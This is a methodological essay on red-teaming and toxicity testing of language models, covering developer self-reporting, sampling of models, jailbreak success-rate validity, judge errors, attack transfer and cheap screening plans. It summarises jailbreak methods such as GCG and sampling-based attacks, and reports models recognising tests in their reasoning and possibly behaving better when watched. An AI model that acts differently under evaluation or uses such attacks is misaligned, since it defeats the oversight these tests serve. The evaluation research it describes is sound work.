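Testing specifically for abuse can be quick. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* describes a run of about 30 minutes on a laptop, using the company's own open-source red-teaming tool. The test had separate categories for hate, harassment and insults, so it could detect rudeness that OpenAI's combined score may miss. It used GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, and the results may not apply when reasoning is on. Promptfoo had a commercial interest in showing what its tool could do.

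### How far to trust a developer's figures

The strongest argument for developers' own tests is that developers can fix the problems they find. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it found both models had become easier to jailbreak and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Outsiders who found the weakness after release could only have reported it, and users would have remained exposed until OpenAI responded.

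Developers can also use real conversations, which outsiders seldom have. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Sol would have handled 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 42 times, compared with 66 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two equally well-behaved models would differ by that much by chance about one time in fifty, so even 50,000 tasks give only moderately strong evidence when failures are this rare. The GPT-5.6 card has a section on using the same approach to forecast changes in disallowed content. Simulating real conversations this way is probably the best available method for estimating how often ordinary users will see abusive answers.

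Access to a model's reasoning also helps, because it can show when the model has recognised a test and may be behaving better than it would in use. In the coding study, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of cases and GPT-6 Astra's in 8.83%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. These figures include only awareness expressed in words. If the same happens in toxicity tests, scores could be too favourable, and testers who see only the final answers would have little chance of noticing.

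However, developers benefit from good results, and they choose the tests, the graders and which figures to publish. They can also train a model on prompts similar to those in the test. OpenAI partly addresses this in its jailbreak tests, where half of the prompts come from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data. OpenAI still runs the test itself, so readers have to trust its statement that it did not use this attacker for training.

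Companies can also publish their test results late. In 2025, Fortune reported that the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston had criticized Google for releasing its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and without key safety results. He suggested that Google might not have finished testing the model, or was holding back results until the model reached all its users. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but outsiders could not tell which was correct.

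Companies seem to be disclosing less about their models in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may have happened because the index added companies and revised its questions. The index also covers far more than safety tests, so a low score does not mean that a company's model is toxic.

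Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company was grading its own product, which removed one conflict of interest, although each might benefit from finding faults in a competitor's. This approach also lets a company apply the same prompts and grader to its own models and a competitor's, which separate system cards do not. But the tested models were already public, so the exercise could not prevent a faulty release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its findings on 27 August.

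## Do results on the tested models hold for untested ones?

Developers test mainly their own models, and outside groups test only a few of the rest, so people who choose or regulate a model often have to rely on results for a different one. How far they can rely on those results depends on the study's external validity, which is how well its findings hold beyond the cases it examined. A study can have good external validity for one claim and almost none for another.

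### Four claims and the models each one needs

A red-team study can claim that a failure exists, that it is common across models, that one model is worse than another, or that the failure has a particular cause.

Researchers need only one model to show that a failure exists. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested only GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They report 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, in categories such as data theft and misuse of software tools. They also report that their automated search found 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities as human experts did with the same number of queries, but that ratio could be quite different for another model.

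A claim about how common a failure is needs a defined population, such as all chat models released in the past year, and a sample that represents it. Researchers must also decide whether they are counting models or users. If one model in a hundred writes racist jokes unasked, the failure affects 1% of models, but it could affect half of all users if that model is the most popular.

Researchers can find out which of two models produces more toxic output without testing a representative sample of models, as long as both get the same prompts and the scorer is equally accurate for both. The result doesn't apply to a third model.

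Testing whether something causes a change in toxicity requires versions of a model that differ only in that factor. Zhang and colleagues came close to this for instruction tuning when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In both pairs, the tuned version was much less toxic, which is good evidence that instruction tuning reduces toxicity in those two models. Other developers may tune their models differently, so a general claim would need pairs from several more families (groups of related models, usually from one developer).

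Studies often move from showing that a model can behave badly to claiming how it compares with other models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept that red teaming can provide an "existence proof" of bad behaviour, but they object when researchers turn the same attacks into a success rate and use it to rank models.

### Choosing the models that are easiest to test

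A convenience sample consists of whatever cases are easiest to get. Zhang and colleagues say they chose their models, most of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, partly based on available resources. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, say they lacked the computing power to test several widely used larger models. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers Singapore's languages, tests five similarly small open models and one closed model, GPT-4o mini.

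A convenience sample can show that a failure exists, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common the failure is, because the models that are easy to run may differ in toxicity from the others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 models on the market are small and open, and that 5% of their answers are toxic, compared with 1% for the other 40. The average across all 100 models is 3.4%, but a study of five small open models would find about 5%. Testing 50 of them would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 5%.

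Testing more models therefore reduces the effect of chance, but it can correct this kind of bias only if the models are more varied. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages, states selection criteria that call for both open and closed models, several major developers, and more than one generation from the same family. The sample is not random, but readers can see which kinds of model it covers. Models can also become unavailable during a study. xAI withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4 while the work was in progress, so the paper includes only the results collected before then.

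Studies also include some models because the research question requires them. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* tests SeaLLM and SEA-LION, two models with extra training in Southeast Asian languages, to find out whether such training makes them safer. However, they add less variety to the sample than two unrelated models would, because SEA-LION v2 builds on Llama 3 and SeaLLM v3 on Qwen2, and the study also tests a Llama and a Qwen model.

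### Why siblings count for less than their number

Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so a third sibling usually tells researchers less than a model from a new family would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They calculate an effective number, which here means the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise average:

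effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

There are n models in total, with m in each family. The correlation ρ measures how similar scores are within a family. It is 0 if models in the same family score no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 if they always have the same score.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each model's score has variance σ², the average of 12 unrelated scores has variance σ²/12. With three models per family, each score also tends to be too high or too low together with those of its two siblings, which raises the variance to (σ²/12) × (1 + 2ρ). For four families of three and a correlation of 0.6,

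12 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 5.5

So 12 models provide about as much information as five or six unrelated ones. If half of the 12 showed a certain failure, the usual approximation would give a 95% margin of error of about 42 percentage points, based on an effective number of 5.5 models. The margin would be about 28 points if the 12 models were unrelated.

The correlation of 0.6 is illustrative, and the true value probably varies with the family and the kind of prompt. But at any substantial correlation, adding more models from the same families helps little. Doubling the study to six models from each of the four families would raise the effective number of models only from 5.5 to 6. Adding four models, each from a new family, would raise it to 8.4.

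Luong and colleagues' study is a real example. It includes 11 models, but Orca 2 is a version of Llama 2 with further training, and OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr are versions of Mistral 7B. Grouped by origin, there are five Llama 2 models, four from Mistral AI's line, ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini Pro. For families of unequal size, the formula becomes

effective number = n² / (n + ρ × Σ m(m − 1))

where the sum runs over the families. With ρ at 0.6, this gives 121 / (11 + 0.6 × 32), or about 4.

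Their results also show how much the correlation can vary. Mistral 7B, Zephyr and OpenChat had similar average toxicity scores of 54.4, 53.9 and 58.5 out of 100. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Orca 2 scored 23.0 and 41.8 even though they start from the same base model, so the difference must come mainly from their later training. An untested model's origin is therefore a weak guide to its toxicity if its developer has trained it differently.

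### Does toxicity fall as models get larger?

To get prompts that people really use, Luong and colleagues started with a public collection of a million conversations between users and 25 chatbots. They kept the 6,571 opening prompts whose answers the classifier HateBERT rated as probably hateful. They gave these prompts to five open models and scored the new answers on Perspective API's six attributes. For each attribute, they kept the 1,000 prompts whose answers scored highest on average across the five models. Removing duplicates left 2,546 prompts, which form the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset (TET).

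The models they tested on TET are now several generations old, but the results are still useful because some families appear in more than one size:

| Model | Used to select the prompts? | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Yes | 22.99 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | No | 18.32 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | No | 17.90 |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | 41.79 |
| Orca 2 13B | No | 43.33 |

Toxicity falls with size in Llama 2 but rises slightly in Orca 2, so predicting the larger Orca model's toxicity from the Llama trend would have given the wrong direction. The direction can also depend on the attribute. From the smaller Orca model to the larger, the profanity score rose from 38.2 to 42.0, while the identity attack score fell from 27.8 to 21.7.

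The way the prompts were selected makes even the trend in Llama 2 doubtful. Luong and colleagues kept the prompts that had drawn the most toxic answers from five models, including the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Orca 2. This probably raised those five models' scores relative to the others, so some of the fall from 22.99 to 18.32 may come from the selection rather than from model size. The two larger Llama 2 models were not used in the selection, and their scores differ by only 0.42 points, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

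In Orca 2, the selection would have made the smaller model look worse, but the larger one still scored 1.54 points higher. The increase is therefore hard to attribute to the selection, though it is small enough that chance may have contributed.

Tests of other behaviour also show size trends that differ between families. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports how often models refuse to help invade someone's privacy. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 79.8% of cases and the 70B version in 57.8%. In the Mixtral family, the larger model refused more often, in 73.0% of cases against 63.2%. The paper concludes that smaller models generally protect privacy better, with Mixtral as an exception, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also did slightly better than the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash.

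### Leaving out one family at a time

Researchers can check whether a finding depends on a particular model family by leaving that family out. To test a rule for predicting toxicity, they fit it to all the families except one, predict the omitted family's scores, and record the errors. They repeat this until each family has been left out once. If the errors are much larger than in a test that holds back models at random, the rule's accuracy depended on data from models in the same family, and it will probably do badly on a new family.

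The same idea can reveal bias in the choice of prompts. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in many languages, used models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek to find difficult sentences. To check for bias against Meta, for example, the researchers kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four models got wrong, so Meta's model did not affect the choice. They then compared the scores of Meta's models on this subset with their scores on the full test.

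Models from Meta gained 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07 each. For Meta and DeepSeek, the researchers could also leave out the scores of the model that had helped choose the sentences, and a gain remained. So difficult sentences chosen using one model were also unusually difficult for other models from the same company.

If toxicity works in the same way, the larger Llama 2 models were also at some disadvantage on TET, though less than the 7B version. To check this, researchers could repeat the prompt selection using only answers from Mistral, OpenChat and Zephyr, then score the Llama and Orca models on the selected prompts. They would have to leave both Llama 2 and Orca 2 out of the selection because the two share a base model.

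### Open and closed models

Many outside groups can afford to study only open models in depth, so it would help them if closed models were about equally toxic. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports no substantial difference in toxicity between open and closed models and concludes that open models can control toxicity about as well. It adds that techniques for reducing toxicity must be widely available to developers.

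The test behind this finding was poorly suited to detecting a difference. The researchers averaged the Perspective scores of answers from their jailbreak test, which disguises requests for harmful help, instead of using prompts designed to draw out abuse. Both a refusal and a polite explanation of how to commit a crime get low scores.

Refusal rates among the same answers differed greatly. The o1, Claude and Gemini models refused more than 90% of the requests, while some open models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, refused only about 60%. Suppose a refusal scores 0.02 for toxicity and a polite harmful answer scores 0.05. A model that refuses 95% of requests would then average about 0.02, and one that refuses 60% would average about 0.03. The two would look almost the same on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, even though the second would give harmful help eight times as often.

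The finding therefore supports only the claim that neither group of tested models often used abusive language when faced with jailbreaks. It doesn't show that open and closed models would be equally toxic if someone provoked them with insults or asked for hate speech. *PersonaHate*, in which three closed models refused nearly all direct requests for hateful text, gives some reason to expect a difference. The researchers also suggest that filters around the proprietary models may explain their higher refusal rates. If so, the comparison is partly between open models on their own and proprietary models combined with filters.

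*How Toxic Can You Get?* used EvoTox to test only open models, so it relies on argument to extend its results to closed ones. Corbo and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far their results apply, but give two reasons for thinking the limit is not serious. EvoTox uses only a model's answers, so it would work the same way on a closed model, and DeepSeek-V3 is comparable in scale to closed models such as GPT and Gemini.

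The first reason shows that EvoTox can run on a closed model, but not what results it would produce there. We can't infer those results from tests on other models.

The second reason matters because a search that works on small models might fail on very large ones. The DeepSeek-V3 result shows that this need not happen, but it covers only one model from one developer. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot check how close those models are to DeepSeek-V3 in size. Any difference in results is more likely to come from safety training, which may be stronger in closed models, or from the filters they often run behind. EvoTox's results also show that refusal rates vary between models.

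The argument supports the claim that the EvoTox method can find toxic answers in open models of very different sizes. It doesn't show how toxic GPT or Gemini models would become under the same search. A single search on a closed flagship model is affordable, so a direct test would be more convincing than the argument.

### When attack success rates can show which model is worse

Researchers generalise even when they compare two models they have tested, because they draw conclusions about the models' behaviour as a whole from the particular prompts and judge in the test.

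Which model was more toxic depended on the kind of prompt in tests by Luong and colleagues. On the full TET dataset, ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 24.4 for toxicity and Orca 2 7B averaged 41.8. On 97 prompts that share one jailbreak template, the order reversed, with ChatGPT averaging 58.3 and Orca 2 averaging 25.8. The researchers also tested four of the models on a sample from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. Llama 2 7B was the least toxic of the four on TET, but it was more toxic than both ChatGPT and Orca 2 on the ToxiGen sample.

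Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers can compare attack success rates if two conditions are met. The rates must stand for quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat is inconsistent because it allowed one attack far more attempts per request than the other. GCG, which adds a specially optimised string of characters to the prompt, had a success rate of 31% with one answer per request. Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, but it drew 392 answers per request, and a second program picked the most promising one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time.

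The two figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best sophisticated jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of some jailbreaks comes from repeated attempts.

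A test can be invalid because of its prompts. One published set of harmful requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests under "Political Activities" would clearly lead a model to break OpenAI's policy. The study that published the set counts answers to the other nine as successful attacks, although a model that gives them is not necessarily unsafe.

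Validity can also fail because of the judge, in a way that is easy to overlook. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look much worse than the other. Suppose half of each model's answers are harmful. For model A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often flagged Claude 2.1's safe but distinctive style of answer as harmful, and rarely made this mistake with other models. Researchers comparing models should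 therefore check both of the judge's error rates separately for each model.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show in *What Counts as Attack Success?* how much the choice of judge can matter. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

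They then attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with GCG, using the same 520 requests, and had eight judges rate the same answers. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand and found almost no difference between the models:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

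Researchers using the HarmBench classifier could have concluded that Llama 3 was the safer model, while those using OpenAI's service could have concluded that it was the more dangerous. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers from Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or other weapons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the models measured with OpenAI's service was statistically significant, even though it was caused largely by wrongly flagged refusals.

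All eight judges agreed that a second attack, which disables a model's refusals from the inside, succeeded far more often than GCG. They also agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 GCG answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful. When successful attacks are rare, judges can disagree on most of the cases that decide the ranking.

The human labels come from one person, and most of the requests concern crime and misinformation, not insults. Toxicity may be even harder to judge consistently, since people disagree more about what is hateful than about whether a text explains how to make a bomb. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, report the judge's prompt, version and cut-off, and consider using more than one judge when comparing models. For one judge that rated answers from 1 to 5, raising the cut-off alone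 from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

### Do attacks carry over to other models?

Transfer studies give more direct evidence about untested models, because researchers develop an attack on one model and then try it on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried this with 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

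For each pair of models, the researchers tested whether a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure how similar the models were internally, they gave each one the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether both models' activations grouped the same prompts together.

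Strong jailbreaks transferred well in every pair of very similar models and in some less similar pairs. Transfer was more closely linked to similarity when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. A tester who knows that an untested model closely resembles a tested one therefore has good reason to expect the same weaknesses. However, measuring similarity this way requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The evidence is also narrower than the paper's count of 380 pairs suggests, because that count includes each pair twice, once in each direction, and all the models come from three families.

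Attacks can become weaker when used on another model, as Shelar and Desell's evolved prompts did, but they can also become stronger. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that several attacks, including PAIR and DrAttack, succeeded more often on average on the new model than on the one they were built for. The review points out that weaker models are at particular risk from attacks developed on better protected ones. An attack that rarely succeeds on a well-protected model may therefore succeed more often on untested models, and one that often succeeds on a weak model may succeed less often on them.

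### Can a few prompts predict a full result?

Another approach is to predict a new model's score from a small sample of its answers. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave jailbreak prompts to models from 24 providers and used 79 of the models to test such predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the new model a few prompts that the earlier models have already answered.
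2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Place the models on a map where those with similar answers are close together.
4. Estimate the new model's success rate from its neighbours on the map, and combine this with the rate in its own few answers.

The researchers randomly split the models 200 times into 50 with known results and 29 to predict. With only five prompts, the combined estimate was more accurate than the average of the same provider's other models. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models, where guessing would score about 0.25.

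At that point, though, results from the other models added very little to a short test of the new model itself. Compared with using only the success rate in the new model's own answers, the combined estimate reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, 2 points with ten and no more than 0.3 points with 50.

A random split also makes prediction easier, because when Helm and colleagues predict one model, others from the same family will often be among the 50 with known results. They did not leave out whole families or predict newer models only from older ones. Their results are therefore good evidence about untested models that resemble the tested ones, but weaker evidence about future releases. Most of the predictions also concern whether a model refuses. The simpler of their two judges counts any answer of at least ten characters as a success if it contains no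 standard refusal phrase, so these rates can't replace toxicity scores.

The same study gives reasons not to rely too much on a model's family. The researchers looked for example refusals that made a model harder to jailbreak when placed before a prompt. On average, an example chosen for another model from the same provider worked no better than one chosen for a random model. Examples chosen for the nearest model on the map worked better.

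A test result may not hold even for the same model if its system prompt changes. Helm and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

A group that cannot keep up with new releases most needs to know whether old results hold for a model's successors. Some comparisons suggest that they may not. *XTRUST* (2024) measured average toxicity in ten languages and found that GPT-4 scored higher than Davinci, an older OpenAI model. Some of the study's system prompts told the models to be rude, so GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because it followed instructions better. OpenAI's own hate scores for its Instant models also rose between some versions and fell between others.

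These examples refute the idea that each new version is less toxic than the last, but they are too few to show how often toxicity rises or how much it usually changes. To measure that, researchers could take a large collection of tested models, fit a prediction rule to those released before a cut-off date, and apply it to the later ones. Moving the cut-off forward three months at a time would show how quickly the predictions get worse. The test would have to use the same prompts and scoring tool throughout, so researchers would need either the old models or their saved answers.

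## How can coverage be kept current with limited means?

Results for older models don't reliably predict results for their successors, so a group that wants current figures has to test new releases itself. A small group can give every model it follows a short, cheap test and save its prompt searches, hand-written attacks and human ratings for the few models where they are most likely to reveal toxic output.

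For two researchers with a modest budget, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | When | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Twice a year | Chooses about ten models by written criteria |
| Screen | Within a week of each release | Collects 900 answers: 300 to harmless prompts, 300 to hostile ones and 300 to direct requests for abuse |
| Deeper test | After a bad screen, a new design or a random draw | Runs a prompt search, attacks the model by hand and asks people to rate a sample |
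| Daily check | Every day | Sends 50 fixed prompts to the five most widely used products |

The screen uses three sets of prompts because a model that responds politely to one set may respond abusively to another. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the screen costs about $3 with short answers, or $39 if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time.

### Choosing the models

The group should write down its criteria before it sees any results, so that it can't favor models that turn out to be strikingly toxic. A workable rule is to start with the default model of each of the chatbots with the most users, then add models from families not yet covered, since these usually provide more information than another model from a family already on the list. At least three should be open-weight models, which other researchers can still test after the developer has switched to newer ones. The group should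 also include a smaller version from one or two families, because toxicity doesn't change with size in the same way in every family.

Testing the most popular models helps protect users, but it is a poor way to find gaps in coverage. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published results on all kinds of benchmarks. Five companies had made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. All 40 studies in Iacono's audit included an OpenAI model. A small group may therefore add more by testing a widely used model with few published results than by testing the latest GPT again.

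The group should also keep a list of the models it considered and rejected, with reasons. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a model is missing because it was too expensive, because it refused too often or because nobody thought of it.

### What 300 outputs can establish

Suppose that none of a model's 300 answers to the harmless prompts is toxic. If the true rate of toxic answers is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives

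p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The group can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. One toxic answer among the 300 would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If the group drew its 300 prompts at random from a collection of English web sentences, the limit covers the other sentences in that collection. It doesn't cover German sentences, prompts from angry users, or the same model under different instructions.

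The answers also have to be independent, which is why the screen takes one answer to each of 300 prompts. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts would also give 300 outputs, but if each prompt either always or never led to toxic text, they would contain no more information than 30 answers. A clean result would then put the upper limit on the toxic rate at 9.5%. If the scoring tool detects only 70% of toxic answers, a clean result from the 300-prompt screen limits the true rate to about 1.4%.

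A screen that finds no toxic answers is good evidence against frequent toxicity. A model with a true rate of 2% would produce no toxic answers in only about one screen in 400. But a model with a rate of 0.2% would produce none in 55% of screens, so the group should report the upper limit on the toxicity rate and not describe the model as free of toxicity.

Small differences between releases mean little in a test of this size. If the old and new versions were equally toxic and gave three toxic answers between them, all three would come from the new version about one time in eight. With five toxic answers, this would happen about 3% of the time, so five from the new version and none from the old is a reasonable point to start a deeper test. The hostile prompts need a different rule because they produce toxic answers more often. If a fifth of the answers are toxic, the margin of error is about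 4.5 percentage points either way.

### Can better-chosen prompts shorten the test?

Nearly every model gives safe answers to some prompts, and those prompts reveal little about which models are safer. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, helps to find the more useful ones. It assigns each model a safety level θ. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In a common version of the theory,

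P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose level equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering safely. The information that one answer gives about θ is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information if the model has a 50% chance of answering it safely. If the chance is 99%, the prompt provides only 0.04 units, so the group would need about 25 such prompts to learn as much.

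An adaptive test applies this theory one prompt at a time. The program starts with a rough estimate of the model's level, sends the prompt most informative at that level, updates the estimate from the answer and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, Epoch AI uses the same theory for its capability index, but with whole benchmarks in place of single prompts.

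Recent evidence suggests that the method works for safety tests. *Using Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that short fixed tests and adaptive tests both recovered benchmark scores and rankings from a small fraction of the prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that adaptive testing remained effective across widely different safety benchmarks. It also explains that safety is harder to test this way than ability because scores bunch together near the top of the scale, prompts vary greatly in how well they separate models, and the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm instead of one underlying skill.

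The variety of harms is a particular problem when measuring toxicity, because a single value of θ can't describe a model that never swears but readily writes polite contempt for a minority. A group should therefore estimate separate values for harmless prompts, hostile prompts and direct requests, and check whether even these categories are too broad.

The method is harder to trust for models unlike those used for calibration, because the values of a and b come from earlier models' answers. A new design may fail on prompts that earlier models handled well, and a test of 20 prompts gives few chances to notice. *Using Item Response Theory for AI Safety* detects changes in behaviour with person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a pattern of answers is for a given level. These statistics could also show when the old values don't suit a new model. If a model passes the hardest prompts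 but fails several easy ones, the values probably don't suit it, and the group should run the whole set.

Adaptive testing also can't replace the 300 random prompts, because the program picks prompts for their difficulty and the share of toxic answers among them doesn't estimate the share in any wider collection. Adaptive testing is better suited to ranking models, but it requires answers from many models to the same prompts, which a small group can rarely afford to collect alone.

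### How much a two-dollar pipeline can show

*TriEval*, from June 2026, is a program that tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, designed for researchers without special hardware. It runs on free online services, and all three tests together cost its developers less than $2. Two features of its design are worth copying: all models receive their prompts through the same interface, and adding a model takes one change to the settings.

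The toxicity results are much less useful. The researchers wrote 30 prompts, such as a request for a message telling someone they are worthless, and gave them to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku. They report that all four models refused every request, but the average scores still ranged from 0.050 for Claude Haiku to 0.085 for Mistral. They rank the models by these scores and report that longer, more apologetic refusals score worse.

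The published code doesn't support that explanation. It searches each answer for ten words and phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I won't", and gives any answer that contains one a score of 0.05, whatever its length. If every refusal had contained one, all four models would have averaged exactly 0.05. The differences must come from answers that contained none and were sent to the judge model. For example, the refusal that the paper prints for Gemma begins by saying that the model isn't able to do this, and contains none of the ten. So the ranking partly reflects how closely each model's wording matches the list.

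The opposite error is more dangerous. The list includes the words "harmful" and "inappropriate", so a model that wrote the requested insult and added that it might be harmful would be scored as refusing.

The sample is also small. With no toxic answers to 30 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the toxic answer rate is 9.5%. One table in the paper gives the number of prompts as 10, which would raise the limit to 26%. The paper rates its toxicity results as highly trustworthy, partly because they agree with a figure for instruction-tuned models that it attributes to RealToxicityPrompts. But RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) tested no such models. Claude Haiku was both a tested model and the judge, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict.

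*TriEval*'s truthfulness test shows why somebody has to read a sample of the answers. Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations when the program expected a single letter. In the paper's example, Haiku gave the correct answer, A, but its reply began with "The", so the program would have recorded T.

A similar program could run the screen described above if it had larger random samples, a better way of detecting refusals and a separate judge. *TriEval* shows that testing can be cheap, but all four models it tested date from 2023 or 2024, so it does not make coverage more current.

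### Using other groups' results

A group can save more by not repeating tests that others have already run. *Every Eval Ever* provides a common format for results and a public collection that, by May 2026, covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record covers one test run and states who ran it (the developer, an outside group or the contributor), how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the scores mean. For a toxicity score, the record would state that lower is better, which isn't obvious from the number alone.

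Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the collected runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the most expensive kinds of test. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers. These records are particularly valuable for toxicity testing because researchers can rescore the saved answers when a classifier shuts down and use them to calibrate an adaptive test.

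Many records are too incomplete for a fair comparison, and the collection can flag missing details but can't supply them. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the name of the service or software that ran the model.

Faults can go unnoticed even in detailed records. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with those published by the HELM benchmark. In one reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, the worst score, while the new run produced text. In a toxicity test, empty answers would look perfectly safe. Before relying on a shared score, a group should therefore read some of the answers behind it and rerun perhaps 50 of the prompts.

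### Prompts that leak and prompts nobody can check

Published prompts can leak into the training data of later models, but outsiders can't check private ones.

A group can get some of the benefits of both public and private prompts by drawing 600 at random from one pool, publishing 300 and keeping the rest private. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. When the group later retires and releases the private prompts, readers can confirm that these are the ones it used.

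Comparing the two halves also tests for leakage. Suppose a new model gives no toxic answers to the public prompts and nine to the private ones. If both halves were equally difficult for it, the chance of all nine falling in the private half would be about 1 in 500. The most likely explanation would be that the model, or another model whose answers it was trained on, had been trained on the public half.

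The developer of a closed model sees even the private prompts, so the group should replace some of them every few months. It should also run the old and new prompts once on the same models, so that a change of prompts isn't mistaken for a change in toxicity.

Fresh prompts of the same kind still won't reveal a new kind of failure. In a July 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong argued that fixed datasets and single exchanges miss the weaknesses of next-generation models. He described a method that generates new test data while it examines a model, and a benchmark for attacks spread over several steps, which are almost impossible to detect from one exchange. For example, a model with a long memory might become abusive only after a week of hostile conversation, which single-prompt tests would miss.

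The plan reserves deeper tests for models with new designs as well as for those that do badly on the screen. A new model family, reasoning mode or kind of memory is enough reason to spend a day attacking the model by hand. To catch problems it didn't anticipate, the group also picks a model at random twice a year from those that passed the screen and tests it as thoroughly as one that failed. If these tests often find serious problems, the screen is too weak and the group should change it.

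### How often to test again

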